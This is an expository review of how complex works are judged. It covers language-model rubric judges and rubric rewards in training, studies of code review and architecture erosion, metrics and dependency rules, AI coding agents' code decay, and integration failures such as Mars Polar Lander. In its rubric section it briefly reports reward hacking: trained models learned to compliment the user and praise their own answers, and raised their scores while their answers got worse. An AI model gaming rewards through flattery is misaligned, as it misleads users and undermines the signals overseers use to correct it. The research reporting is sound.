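The method would take a great deal of time for long works. Ranking 100 novels with ten comparisons each takes 500 comparisons. If judges had to read both novels afresh for every comparison, at the 12 hours per book that Wu and colleagues reported, they would need 12,000 hours. A judge who compared the same novels repeatedly would need less time but would rely more on memory. A one-of-a-kind work, such as a city's flood plan, may also have no suitable comparison.

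### Rubrics for judging and training language models

Language models make it easy to apply a long rubric to thousands of texts. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. An answer might gain points for telling the user to seek emergency care, or lose them for a dangerous suggestion. GPT-4.1 decided whether an answer met each criterion, and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

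Writing criteria for each conversation reduces omissions. Someone writing a rubric specifically for the essay on closing the high street would probably ask for evidence about trade. But *HealthBench* measured agreement on single criteria, which doesn't show that the total score ranks two answers as a physician would after reading both.

More detailed criteria don't always help a model judge a whole work, as Wang and colleagues found with their list of merits and faults. Dycke and colleagues had language models work through 45 steps and found that the models tended to carry early mistakes into later answers, though human supervision reduced this.

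Developers also use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this in medicine and science. In one, a judge model checked each criterion and a formula added up the weighted results. In the other, the judge saw all the criteria together and gave one overall score. Training on the overall score gave the best results and clearly beat training on ratings given without a rubric. Rubrics especially helped small judge models recognize better answers. This favours using criteria to guide a holistic judgment instead of replacing it. However, the medical results came from *HealthBench*, which itself scores answers by rubric, so the models may have learned partly to satisfy rubrics.

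A rubric's flaws also matter more in training than in ordinary marking, because the model keeps producing answers and learns from whichever ones score well. If a rubric rewards every relevant warning and ignores length, the model can easily gain points by adding warnings. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which models learned to begin by complimenting the user and to praise their own answers. The researchers then added a rubric that penalized such tricks, but this kind of fix depends on somebody noticing the trick first.

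*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how rubrics score the best answers. As training continues, most answers satisfy the easier criteria, and a rubric that can't distinguish excellent answers from good ones stops steering the model toward better ones. The model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of strong answers, identify what made one better, and add those differences to the rubric. Training with the refined rubrics reduced the problem substantially. The new criteria came from comparing whole answers, the kind of judgment the rubric was meant to break into parts.

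## What do code reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Programmers mostly judge a codebase one change at a time through *code review*, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The author sends the reviewers the changed code and a description of the change. The reviewers compare the new version with the old one, comment on it, and then accept it, reject it or ask for more work. They use an online tool and work at different times, and the changes are generally small so that reviews can be quick and frequent.

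A code review tool shows the lines that the author changed, and usually a few lines around them. Suppose a change adds thirty lines that convert dates between time zones. Every line is correct, but another module already does the same conversion. The program now has two versions, and a programmer who later fixes a bug in one may forget the other. The tool doesn't show this duplication, but the reviewer can open the rest of the code, and someone who has worked on the project for years may remember the other module. So how far a review reaches beyond the changed lines depends on how much of the system the reviewer looks up or already knows.

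### Three quarters of the findings

Developers and managers at Microsoft said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. Bird and Bacchelli report this in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, based on interviews, surveys and a classification of hundreds of review comments.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had already counted what reviewers find. They studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by groups of students. The company's reviewers reported 388 defects and the students 371. A *functional* defect may cause the program to fail when it runs. An *evolvability* defect, which other researchers call a maintainability defect, makes the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone,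 or less compliant with standards. Without the false alarms, the findings divide like this:

| | Company | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Functional defects | 23% | 15% |
| Maintainability defects | 77% | 85% |
| *Share of the maintainability defects:* | | |
| Documentation, such as names and comments | about a third | almost half |
| Layout, such as indentation | about a tenth | about a tenth |
| Structure | 55% | 44% |

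Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) found nearly the same ratio in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, where maintainability accounted for 69 to 81 percent of the changes in three samples. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change, but only two did: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules. They then classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made between submitting code for review and getting it accepted. This count leaves out suggestions that nobody followed, which were 7 to 35 percent of the review comments.

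### Why this is not evidence about architecture

Many maintainability findings concern a single line, so these figures don't show that reviewers spend three quarters of their effort on design. In Beller and colleagues' study, the largest category was changes to explanatory comments in the code, which made up 20 percent of all changes. Changes to names made up another 10 percent.

Structural defects made up about 42 percent of all real defects in the company reviews (0.77 × 0.55), but this category is broad and includes unused code and badly arranged statements. Mäntylä and Lassenius divide structural defects into two groups. To fix an *organization* defect, the programmer rearranges existing code, for example by moving a function to another module. Reviewers can often find such defects by reading only the code in front of them. Fixing a *solution approach* defect requires a different method,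 such as calling an existing function instead of writing a new one. Finding this kind of defect probably takes good knowledge of the development environment and the team's practices.

Some findings concerned design. The company's reviewers pointed out misplaced functionality more often than the students did, and occasionally saw that the program needed a new class, which the students never did. But the company's products had over a million lines each, while the students reviewed 188 lines on average and so had little design to criticize. The company reviewed tasks of 100 to 5,000 lines, usually in meetings of 30 to 90 minutes, so its reviewers saw more of the program at once than someone who approves a small change online.

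The ratio also doesn't measure what reviewers miss. If they report 97 bad names and 3 misplaced modules, the program may have contained 3 misplaced modules or 300. Counting findings gives a missing comment the same weight as a mistake that will set a team back by months. In both groups, the programmers had tested their code before the review, which removed some functional defects and so raised the share of other defects.

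Reviewers who improve hundreds of small things may save a team a lot of work without ever judging the architecture. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two programs that did the same thing but differed in structure. Adding features took 28 percent longer in the program with the worse structure, and fixing errors took 36 percent longer.

### Architecture erosion in OpenStack

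In *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) studied whether reviewers notice architecture by searching their comments for signs of *architecture erosion*, the growing gap between the architecture that developers intended and the one they have built. The comments came from the two largest projects in the cloud-computing platform OpenStack, Nova, which manages virtual servers, and Neutron, which manages networks. Reviewers on these projects wrote 309,311 comments between 2014 and 2018. Li and colleagues read 21,274 of them and found 502 about erosion, in 472 discussions.

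The most common subjects were:

- violations of the intended architecture, such as code that bypasses a layer (75 discussions)
- the same functionality in more than one component (73)
- cyclic dependencies, in which components depend on each other in a ring (56)
- functionality that is no longer needed (39).

Some of these are hard to see in the changed lines alone. A cyclic dependency resembles the looped timeline of wedding, fire, trial and flood, since each link can look reasonable and the fault lies in the ring. One reviewer pointed out that a piece of code already existed in another module and suggested moving it to a shared one. That is the mistake in the time-zone example, and the reviewer caught it by knowing more than the change showed. (Cycles can be easier to notice than they sound, because in Python, the language of both projects, they sometimes cause an error when the program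 starts.)

Such comments are rare. The 502 make up 2.4 percent of the comments that Li and colleagues read, but this overstates their frequency, because 20,211 of those comments came from a search for words such as "layer", "violation" and "cyclic". The other 1,063 were a random sample of the comments without any of the keywords, and only 7 of them were about erosion. At that rate, the 289,100 comments without keywords would contain about 1,900 on erosion (7 ÷ 1,063 × 289,100). Adding the 495 from the keyword search gives about 0.8 percent of all comments. Because the estimate is based on only seven cases, the number of missed comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 800 to 3,900. The keyword search probably missed more than it found, so the list of common subjects partly reflects the choice of keywords.

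When reviewers did raise a problem, developers usually fixed it and merged the change, doing so in 312 of the 472 discussions (66 percent). They merged the change without a fix in 49 (10 percent) and abandoned it in the other 111. Li and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of the problems were addressed, but they count the abandoned changes as successes. Of those changes, 79 had failed automated checks, so the remark about architecture may not have been the reason for dropping them. The 66 percent is a safer measure of how much review helped.

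Discussions of erosion declined over the five years, both in number and as a share of all comments. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the architecture was becoming stable. Reviewers could also have become less attentive to erosion, and a count of discussions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers rarely discuss architecture because they focus on the submitted code and may not know the system's design or be thinking about it. They draw on work by Paixao and colleagues, who also found that reviews can improve an architecture. Many of the discussions of architectural erosion in OpenStack described the problem as a bug, so participants may not have realized that it affected the design.

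One remedy is to choose reviewers who know the architecture. Li, Liang and Avgeriou (2023), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for Architecture Violations*, argue that at least one reviewer of a change should be aware of possible violations. They collected 547 review comments on violations from Nova, Neutron and two projects in the Qt software family. More than 200 reviewers wrote these comments over about eight years, an average of fewer than three each. A program that compared past comments and the locations of files recommended suitable reviewers more accurately than an existing tool. They did not test whether following the recommendations would catch more violations.

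### Design improvements by accident

Counting comments misses any improvement that nobody discusses, so *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2019) measured the code itself before and after review. A *code smell* is a sign of poor design, such as a "god class" that does too many unrelated jobs or a "lazy class" that does too little to be worth keeping. The team looked for six kinds of smell in 21,879 reviews from seven Java projects.

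They measured a smell's severity by dividing a metric by its threshold. For example, if a class scores 60 for complexity and the threshold is 40, the severity is 1.5. If revisions during the review reduce the score to 50, the severity falls to 1.25. They compared the first submitted version of each file with the last version after review.

Of 128,691 reviewed files, counting a file again each time it was reviewed, 70 percent had at least one smell when they entered review. Severity fell during review in only 4 percent of the files with a smell. The team read the discussions behind 365 of these improvements. In 95 percent of them, no reviewer had mentioned the smell or any other design problem, and the improvement was a side effect of another request. In one case, a reviewer asked for more logging in a small class. The new code connected the class more closely to the rest of the program, which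 made the class less "lazy" by the metric.

This is strong evidence that reviewers in these projects seldom set out to fix such smells, but weaker evidence that they overlook them. A reviewer may notice that a file is badly designed and still think it unfair to demand a redesign from someone who has changed three lines. Authors may also tidy their code before submitting it because they know somebody will read it, and a comparison that starts at submission leaves this out. Most of the six smells concern a single class, and a program whose classes are all free of smells can still have a bad architecture.

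Pascarella and colleagues found that severity fell more often when more people took part in a review and when they commented more on the file, and less often when only the author approved the change. They adjusted for file size and the amount of code changed, among other things. But they also found that most improvements were accidental, which suggests that active reviews help mainly by prompting more revision rather than by getting reviewers to discuss design.

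Other studies link review to better code. Morales and colleagues found more code smells in components that received little review. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. Both results are correlations, and teams may skip review for changes that differ in other ways, such as urgent repairs.

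### Code that passes its tests and fails review

AI-written code gives researchers a new way to study what reviewers add. Benchmarks usually score such code with automated tests, which check whether the program gives the right results. If reviewers reject code that passes, their reasons show what the tests missed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a small experiment in its *Research Update* of August 2025. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

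Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as code that was hard to maintain. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, while the original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and both projects have higher standards than many others.

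In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the people who decide which changes those projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They weren't told who or what had written each patch. The patches were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems that programmers had already solved.

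The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 percent of them. But they rated about 85 percent of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so disagreements among maintainers over details probably explain many of the rejections.

METR used the 68 percent as a baseline. Its figures imply that, averaged over the models, about 58 percent of the AI patches passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 23 percent, a gap of 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34 percent, which reduces the gap to 24 points. The baseline comes from a sample of 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A baseline of 55 percent would make the gap about 16 points, and one of 81 percent would make it about 30. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, but the gap remains large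 at either end of that range.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now a year old. The review itself was partly artificial. The maintainers knew the patches had passed tests but could not run their usual automated checks. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

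The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Breaking other code is the reason most closely tied to the rest of the system. A reviewer with the project's style guide could often spot a breach of convention from the patch alone.

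The March study can show only a limited amount about architecture because its human patches changed about 17 lines on average. A repair that small can violate a design rule, but it seldom involves a decision about how to organize a program. The tasks in the 2025 experiment were much larger, at over 500 changed lines, but METR did not score architecture separately there. Both studies test whether one change fits a project, not what happens to a codebase after a thousand changes that each depart slightly from the design, which is how erosion usually happens.

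### AI as the reviewer

Language models can also review code, and they don't get tired. The survey by Yang and colleagues, whose current version covers 327 studies published up to 2025, finds them good at proposing improvements to code. It also reports a "context gap", because the models often work without the project's history or the constraints of its architecture. A model without that context is limited in the same way as a human reviewer who looks only at the changed lines, but it lacks the years of experience with the project that could help a human compensate.

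The survey also cites some studies suggesting that AI-assisted review can create extra work, since people have to verify what the model reports. It adds that the usual benchmarks don't measure how useful a model's comments are to developers. A model can score well by writing comments like those that human reviewers wrote in the past. If fewer than one in a hundred of those concern architecture, as the OpenStack figures suggest, the score will depend almost entirely on comments about other things.

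It is hard to find a direct test from 2026 of whether AI reviewers detect design problems or only local defects. Researchers could run one by planting the faults, as Ahuja and colleagues did with stories. They could take a sound codebase, prepare changes that each add a duplicate function, a cyclic dependency or a call that bypasses a layer, and mix them with harmless changes. They could then compare a model that sees only the change with one that can search the whole codebase. Human reviewers would need the same test, because the studies of their comments don't show how many design faults they missed.

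Access to the whole codebase should help most with duplicates and cycles, since the evidence for both is in the code. It should help less with violations of the intended architecture, because the code may not reveal what its designers intended. If forty modules call the database directly, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a forty-first follows the design or erodes it further. Somebody has to write the intention down, for example as a rule about which modules may depend on which, before a person or a model can check a change against it.

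## Can good architecture be written down as metrics and rules?

Software engineers have three main ways to write down how they want a program organized so that a computer can check it. A *metric* is a number that measures some quality of the code, such as how much its modules depend on each other. A *conformance rule* states which parts of a program may depend on which, and a tool checks it automatically. A *fitness function* is an automated test of any property the whole system should keep, including those that appear only when the program runs, such as speed. The three overlap, since a conformance rule or a metric with a limit can serve as a fitness function.

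### Two codebases with similar coupling

Programmers have judged designs by coupling and cohesion since the 1970s. *Coupling* is how much a module depends on other modules, and *cohesion* is how closely the parts of one module are related. A program with low coupling and high cohesion comes close to Simon's near-decomposability, so a programmer can usually change one module without thinking about the rest.

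Standard coupling metrics count the direct links of each class or file, so they can miss many indirect links, where one file depends on another only through a third. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) compared an early version of the Mozilla browser with a large commercial system. The two scored 5.39 and 4.86 on a common coupling metric, so they looked about equally tangled. When the researchers also followed indirect links, they found that 33 percent of Mozilla's files belonged to a single *cyclic group*, in which every file depends directly or indirectly on every other. The largest such group in the commercial system held only 3.5 percent of its files. A change to any of the 561 files in Mozilla's group could affect 1,009 files, about 60 percent of the program.

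Baldwin and colleagues studied 1,286 releases of 17 applications and found that most releases had one dominant cyclic group. Its files were often spread across many modules, which makes the group hard for an architect to detect. A directory tree, like a table of contents, shows how someone sorted the parts rather than how they interact.

### One added line

*Propagation cost* measures these indirect links for a whole system. It is the share of module pairs in which one module can reach the other by following dependencies. Each module also counts as reaching itself, so a system of N modules has N² pairs:

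propagation cost = (number of pairs in which the first module reaches the second) ÷ N².

Suppose a program has four modules. The account page (A) depends on billing (B), billing depends on storage (C), and storage depends on the log (D). Counting itself, A reaches four modules, B reaches three, C reaches two and D reaches one. The propagation cost is therefore 10 pairs out of 16, or 62.5 percent. Then a programmer who wants the log to include the user's name adds a line to D that calls a function in A. The line looks harmless to a reviewer, but it lets every module reach every other, which raises the propagation cost to 100 percent.

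The result depends on how the dependencies are arranged as well as on how many there are:

| Dependencies among four modules | Number of dependencies | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% |
| A depends on B, C and D | 3 | 43.75% |
| A on B, B on C, C on D | 3 | 62.5% |
| The same chain, plus D on A | 4 | 100% |

Propagation cost is the average share of the system that a change to one module could affect, if "A depends on B" means that a change to B may force a change to A. It doesn't account for how likely a change is, so a call to a date function that nobody has touched in ten years counts as much as a call to a module that the team rewrites every week. Simon's near-decomposable systems have many weak links, which propagation cost treats like strong ones. A high figure is therefore a reason to look at the design, but it doesn't prove that the design is bad.

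### Do the numbers track anything real?

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin's *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) used dependency metrics to compare the operating system Linux with the first version of Mozilla, and found Linux more modular. Mozilla's developers had later redesigned the program to make it more modular, and the new version scored significantly more modular than the first, and more modular than Linux. So the scores improved when skilled people set out to improve a structure. The paper calls its results exploratory, and a better score does not by itself show that the new Mozilla was easier to work on.

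Sturtevant (2013) looked for that kind of benefit in his doctoral thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*. He measured the architecture of eight versions of one software firm's product, using the techniques of MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, and compared it with records of defects, productivity and staff turnover. Differences in architectural complexity could account for 50 percent drops in productivity, three times as many defects for the same amount of code, and roughly tenfold increases in turnover. These differences are large, but they are correlations from a single firm. The most tangled files may also handle the product's hardest tasks, and would then have more defects under any design.

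The evidence for other metrics is weaker. *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues, 2012) tested whether five popular metrics of cohesion agree. The researchers used a program to *refactor* eight Java systems, changing the structure of the code but not its behaviour, and tracked how the metrics changed. Over more than 3,000 refactorings, the metrics disagreed in 55 percent of cases. A repeat with over 78,000 refactorings gave the same figure.

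Such disagreements can arise even over a small class. Suppose a class has four functions that all use one shared variable, and someone moves in four more variables, each used by only one function. If cohesion is the share of function pairs that have a variable in common, it stays at 100 percent. If cohesion is the share of the class's variables that an average function uses, it falls from 100 percent to 40 percent (2 of 5). Both are sensible readings of "belong together", so choosing one is a judgment about design.

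In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) compared code metrics with the effort that hired developers needed for maintenance tasks on four systems that did the same job but differed in design. The metrics were not consistent with each other, and only a system's size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more effort. Four systems are too few to settle the matter, but critics of code metrics make a similar claim in a debate that has lasted about forty years, that size is the only reliable predictor of maintenance effort. Since most other metrics also rise with size, a metric is useful only if adding it to a count of lines improves the prediction.

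Teams commonly use metrics to find the worst areas of the code and repair those. Sjøberg and colleagues warn that such local improvements can inadvertently cause more problems for the system as a whole, so they advise teams to evaluate that as well. The warning applies to anyone who judges a work by its parts.

### Rules about who may depend on whom

A conformance rule leaves aside how good a design is in general and tests whether the code matches one particular design. Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced an influential method of this kind, the *reflexion model*, in 1995. An engineer draws the intended architecture as boxes and arrows and writes a map that assigns every source file to a box. A tool then extracts the actual dependencies from the code and compares them with the drawing. It reports three kinds of result:

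- *Convergence*: an arrow in the drawing matches a dependency in the code.
- *Divergence*: the code contains a dependency that the drawing lacks.
- *Absence*: the drawing has an arrow that nothing in the code matches.

Absences reveal omissions that a reviewer may well miss when reading only the code that exists, such as a payment module that never calls a required fraud check. The method depends on an accurate map, though. If the engineer assigns a file to the wrong box, the tool can report a false violation or hide a real one.

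Newer tools make such checks part of everyday work. With ArchUnit, a free library for Java, a programmer writes a rule as an ordinary test, for example that no class in the storage package may depend on a class in the account package. The test runs whenever somebody changes the code. ArchUnit can also forbid cycles between packages. It can store a list of existing violations so that only new ones fail, which lets a team tolerate forty modules that already call the database directly while blocking any more.

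If the team uses layer numbers as a certificate, from 4 for the account page down to 1 for the log, the rule lets the tool reject the new line in D without examining any other module, because the line makes D depend on a module with a higher number. Propagation cost would also reveal the damage, but someone would have to recalculate it for the whole program and then work out which of the four dependencies to remove.

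### Fitness functions and their combinations

In *Building Evolutionary Architectures* (2017), Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua extended automated tests to a much wider range of properties. They borrowed the term "fitness function" from evolutionary computing, where it means a score for how close a candidate solution comes to the goal. Their fitness functions might check for the absence of cycles, page load time, or the program's ability to recover when a server fails.

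They distinguish *atomic* fitness functions, which test one property, from *holistic* ones, which test several together, and give an example of why both are needed. A system has to serve many users quickly, and for security reasons it must not use stale data. To make it fast enough, the developers store copies of recent data in a cache. Each test passes when run separately, the speed test with the cache on and the security test with it off. But with the cache on, the data become too old to pass the security test. Only a test of both properties in the same configuration reveals the conflict.

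A team can't test every combination of properties, so it has to guess which properties may conflict, much as someone designing a rubric has to guess which criteria interact.

### Following every rule and getting worse

Dependency rules can't determine whether module boundaries are in the right place. David Parnas showed in 1972 how much their placement matters by comparing two designs for a small program that builds an alphabetical index. The first has a module for each step of the work: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores a line of text. Both designs work, but changing how lines are stored means editing every module in the first and only one in the second. A tool that enforced the first design's boundaries would report no violations before or after the change.

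So good boundaries depend on which changes will come, and nobody can learn that from the code alone. Judging whether the boundaries fit their purpose requires knowing the users and the business.

Code can also obey good rules while its design gets worse. Suppose a rule forbids billing from depending on the account page, but a programmer working on billing needs a function from that page. Copying the function into billing obeys the rule and leaves the propagation cost unchanged, but creates a duplicate. Two modules may also communicate through a shared database table. If a programmer changes the meaning of a column for one module, the other breaks. A dependency checker would miss this connection because neither module calls the other.

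A team can improve a metric in the same way. For example, suppose a program has eight files, four of which form a cycle while the other four stand alone. Its propagation cost is 20 out of 64 pairs, or about 31 percent. If someone pastes the four tangled files into one, the program has five files and a propagation cost of 5 out of 25, or 20 percent, but the tangle is still there inside the long file. A limit on file size would block this trick, but someone would have to anticipate the trick to set the limit.

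### Agents that extend their own code

AI coding agents make small changes quickly, so a design that worsens slightly with each change can deteriorate within days. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems split into a total of 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem and extends its own code at each later one. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent decides how to organize it. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, and later stages add other languages. An agent that has written the rules of Python into every part of the program then has to rewrite much of it.

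The main quality measure, which the paper calls *structural erosion*, begins with the complexity of each function:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(number of lines).

*Cyclomatic complexity* counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each added branch. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and a mass of 200 (20 × √100), and ten small functions with a mass of 16 each. Its erosion is 56 percent (200 ÷ 360). If an agent adds ten branches and 44 lines to the big function, erosion rises to 69 percent (360 ÷ 520). If it instead puts the ten branches into five new functions of 9 lines each, erosion falls to 49 percent (200 ÷ 405).

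Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose during 77 percent of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a helper function.

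The team also measured 473 human-run Python projects of all sizes. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, against 0.68 in the agents' programs, and rose over time in 53 percent of the human-run projects. The paper reports that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That ratio is less informative than it looks, because each agent step added a whole feature to a small, new program, while each step in a human-run project was a sampled change to a codebase that might have been years old.

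This kind of erosion also differs from the architecture erosion that reviewers discussed in OpenStack. The erosion score measures how complexity is distributed among functions, so a program can score well even if its modules depend on each other in a ring. An agent could bring the score to zero by cutting every complex function into arbitrary pieces. No agent passed all the tests for any problem, and the agents' code passed the core tests in 64.6 percent of stages at the start but only 35.5 percent at the end. The benchmark doesn't show that erosion caused the failures, since the later stages may have been harder.

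The team tried two prompts for better code on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan. The list lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, and the plan lowered it to 0.29. But the programs mostly started cleaner and then decayed at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the list finished with better code than it had at the start. The prompts also lowered the share of stages in which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8 percent to 9.2 percent with the list and 8.2 percent with the plan.

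### Enforced layers at OpenAI

Some teams enforce their rules instead of asking agents to follow them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which the company's agent, Codex, writes all the code. The team started with three engineers and an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged about 1,500 changes. Agents do almost all the reviewing, and human review is optional.

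The team first put its guidance for the agents into one big instruction file. The file crowded out the task and went out of date. It was also hard to check automatically, which made it advice rather than a certificate in Feuilloley's terms. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and automated checks test whether those documents are current and correctly linked.

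The team divided each business area into six strict layers, from data types at one end to the user interface at the other, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as logging in, enter through a single interface. Custom *linters*, programs that scan code for forbidden patterns, enforce these limits and others on naming and file size. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo remarks that a company would normally postpone an architecture this strict until it had hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

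The layers alone did not keep the code clean. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, so they spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up with the agents. They then wrote down further principles, including a preference for shared functions over homemade copies, because a dependency rule allows such duplication. Agents now regularly search for code that departs from these principles and propose repairs, most of which people can review in under a minute.

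This is a company's account of its own product, with no comparison group and no published figures on defects or structure. It does suggest a follow-up to *SlopCodeBench*, which used prompts to request good code but did not enforce it. Running the same 36 problems with linters that block violations would show whether enforcement slows the decay or only moves it to places the rules don't cover.

People still chose the six layers, and a linter that keeps agents within them can't show whether a different division would have been better. The software designer Martin Fowler's website has a commentary on OpenAI's account, also titled *Harness Engineering*. The commentary argues that such systems try to make developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far", and should direct human input to where it matters most. Lopopolo says his team is still learning where human input matters most, and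 does not yet know how the architecture of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold together over years.

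## Why do systems fail when each component passed its own checks?

A conformance rule can confirm that billing is allowed to call storage, but not that the call means the same thing in both modules. If billing sends prices in dollars and storage records them as cents, each module can pass its own tests while the program charges the wrong amount. This is an *integration failure*, which arises from how components interact even though each meets its own specification. Reports on real failures show how careful people miss such mismatches. They also show that failures often fit this definition only partly, because a component may also have had a fault of its own.

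### Engines off at 40 metres

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built Mars Polar Lander for a NASA mission managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The spacecraft stopped transmitting on 3 December 1999 as it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere. It was supposed to resume after landing but never did. Because it sent no data during the descent, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause. The review board considered 33 possible failures and judged seven plausible. It found compelling evidence for one of the seven, in which the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

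The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground. When a magnetic sensor in any leg signalled contact with the surface, the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. But the jolt of unfolding could also trigger a sensor briefly. The software read each sensor 100 times a second, and if two readings in a row showed contact, it recorded that the leg had touched down. At 40 metres, it checked that no sensor was showing contact and began to act on its records. By then the false signal had ended, so the sensor passed the check, but the record remained. The engines would have stopped at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

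Engineers had examined both the legs and the software. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but nobody recognized its importance. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. Testers also simulated a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. JPL says this gave the engineers some confidence.

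Under the lander's system requirements, the software was not to use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. This rule should have prevented the failure, but it did not mention false signals, and whoever wrote the software specification left it out, so no test covered it. Another requirement made matters worse. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, so as a sensible precaution the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. As a result, it was already reading them when the legs unfolded.

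One test, on 4 June 1998, did combine the legs and the flight software, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals while the legs unfolded. Technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing up on the footpads made the sensors indicate a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again. The fault went unnoticed until an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway. The team fixed it with one line of code that clears the record before each new check.

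### A file with too many entries

Cloudflare (2025) traced an outage of its network to assumptions in two systems. The company relays traffic for many websites, and one module of its software scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query listed the traits, or "features", that the scoring model uses, and Cloudflare sent the resulting file to all its machines.

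On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables that they could already use. The change did this correctly. But the query that built the file did not name the database it wanted, because its authors had assumed that only one would ever appear in the results. It now listed features from a second one too, and the file grew to more than 200 entries. The bot module reserved memory for at most 200, which had looked ample because it normally used about 60. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled, which would give only about 120 entries, so its account leaves part of the increase unexplained.)

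When the newer version of Cloudflare's software read the oversized file, it crashed, and visitors to many sites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first only some runs of the query produced a bad file. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly, and the company suspected an attack.

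Cloudflare doesn't say how it had tested the permission change or the query, so we can't tell from its account whether every component had passed its checks. Building the file under the new permissions and loading it on one machine would have exposed the crash. The company now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users.

### MCAS in pieces

The checks on the Boeing 737 MAX involved far more people and documents. Its engines differed in size and placement from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added a function called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. Two of these aircraft crashed,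 in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor.

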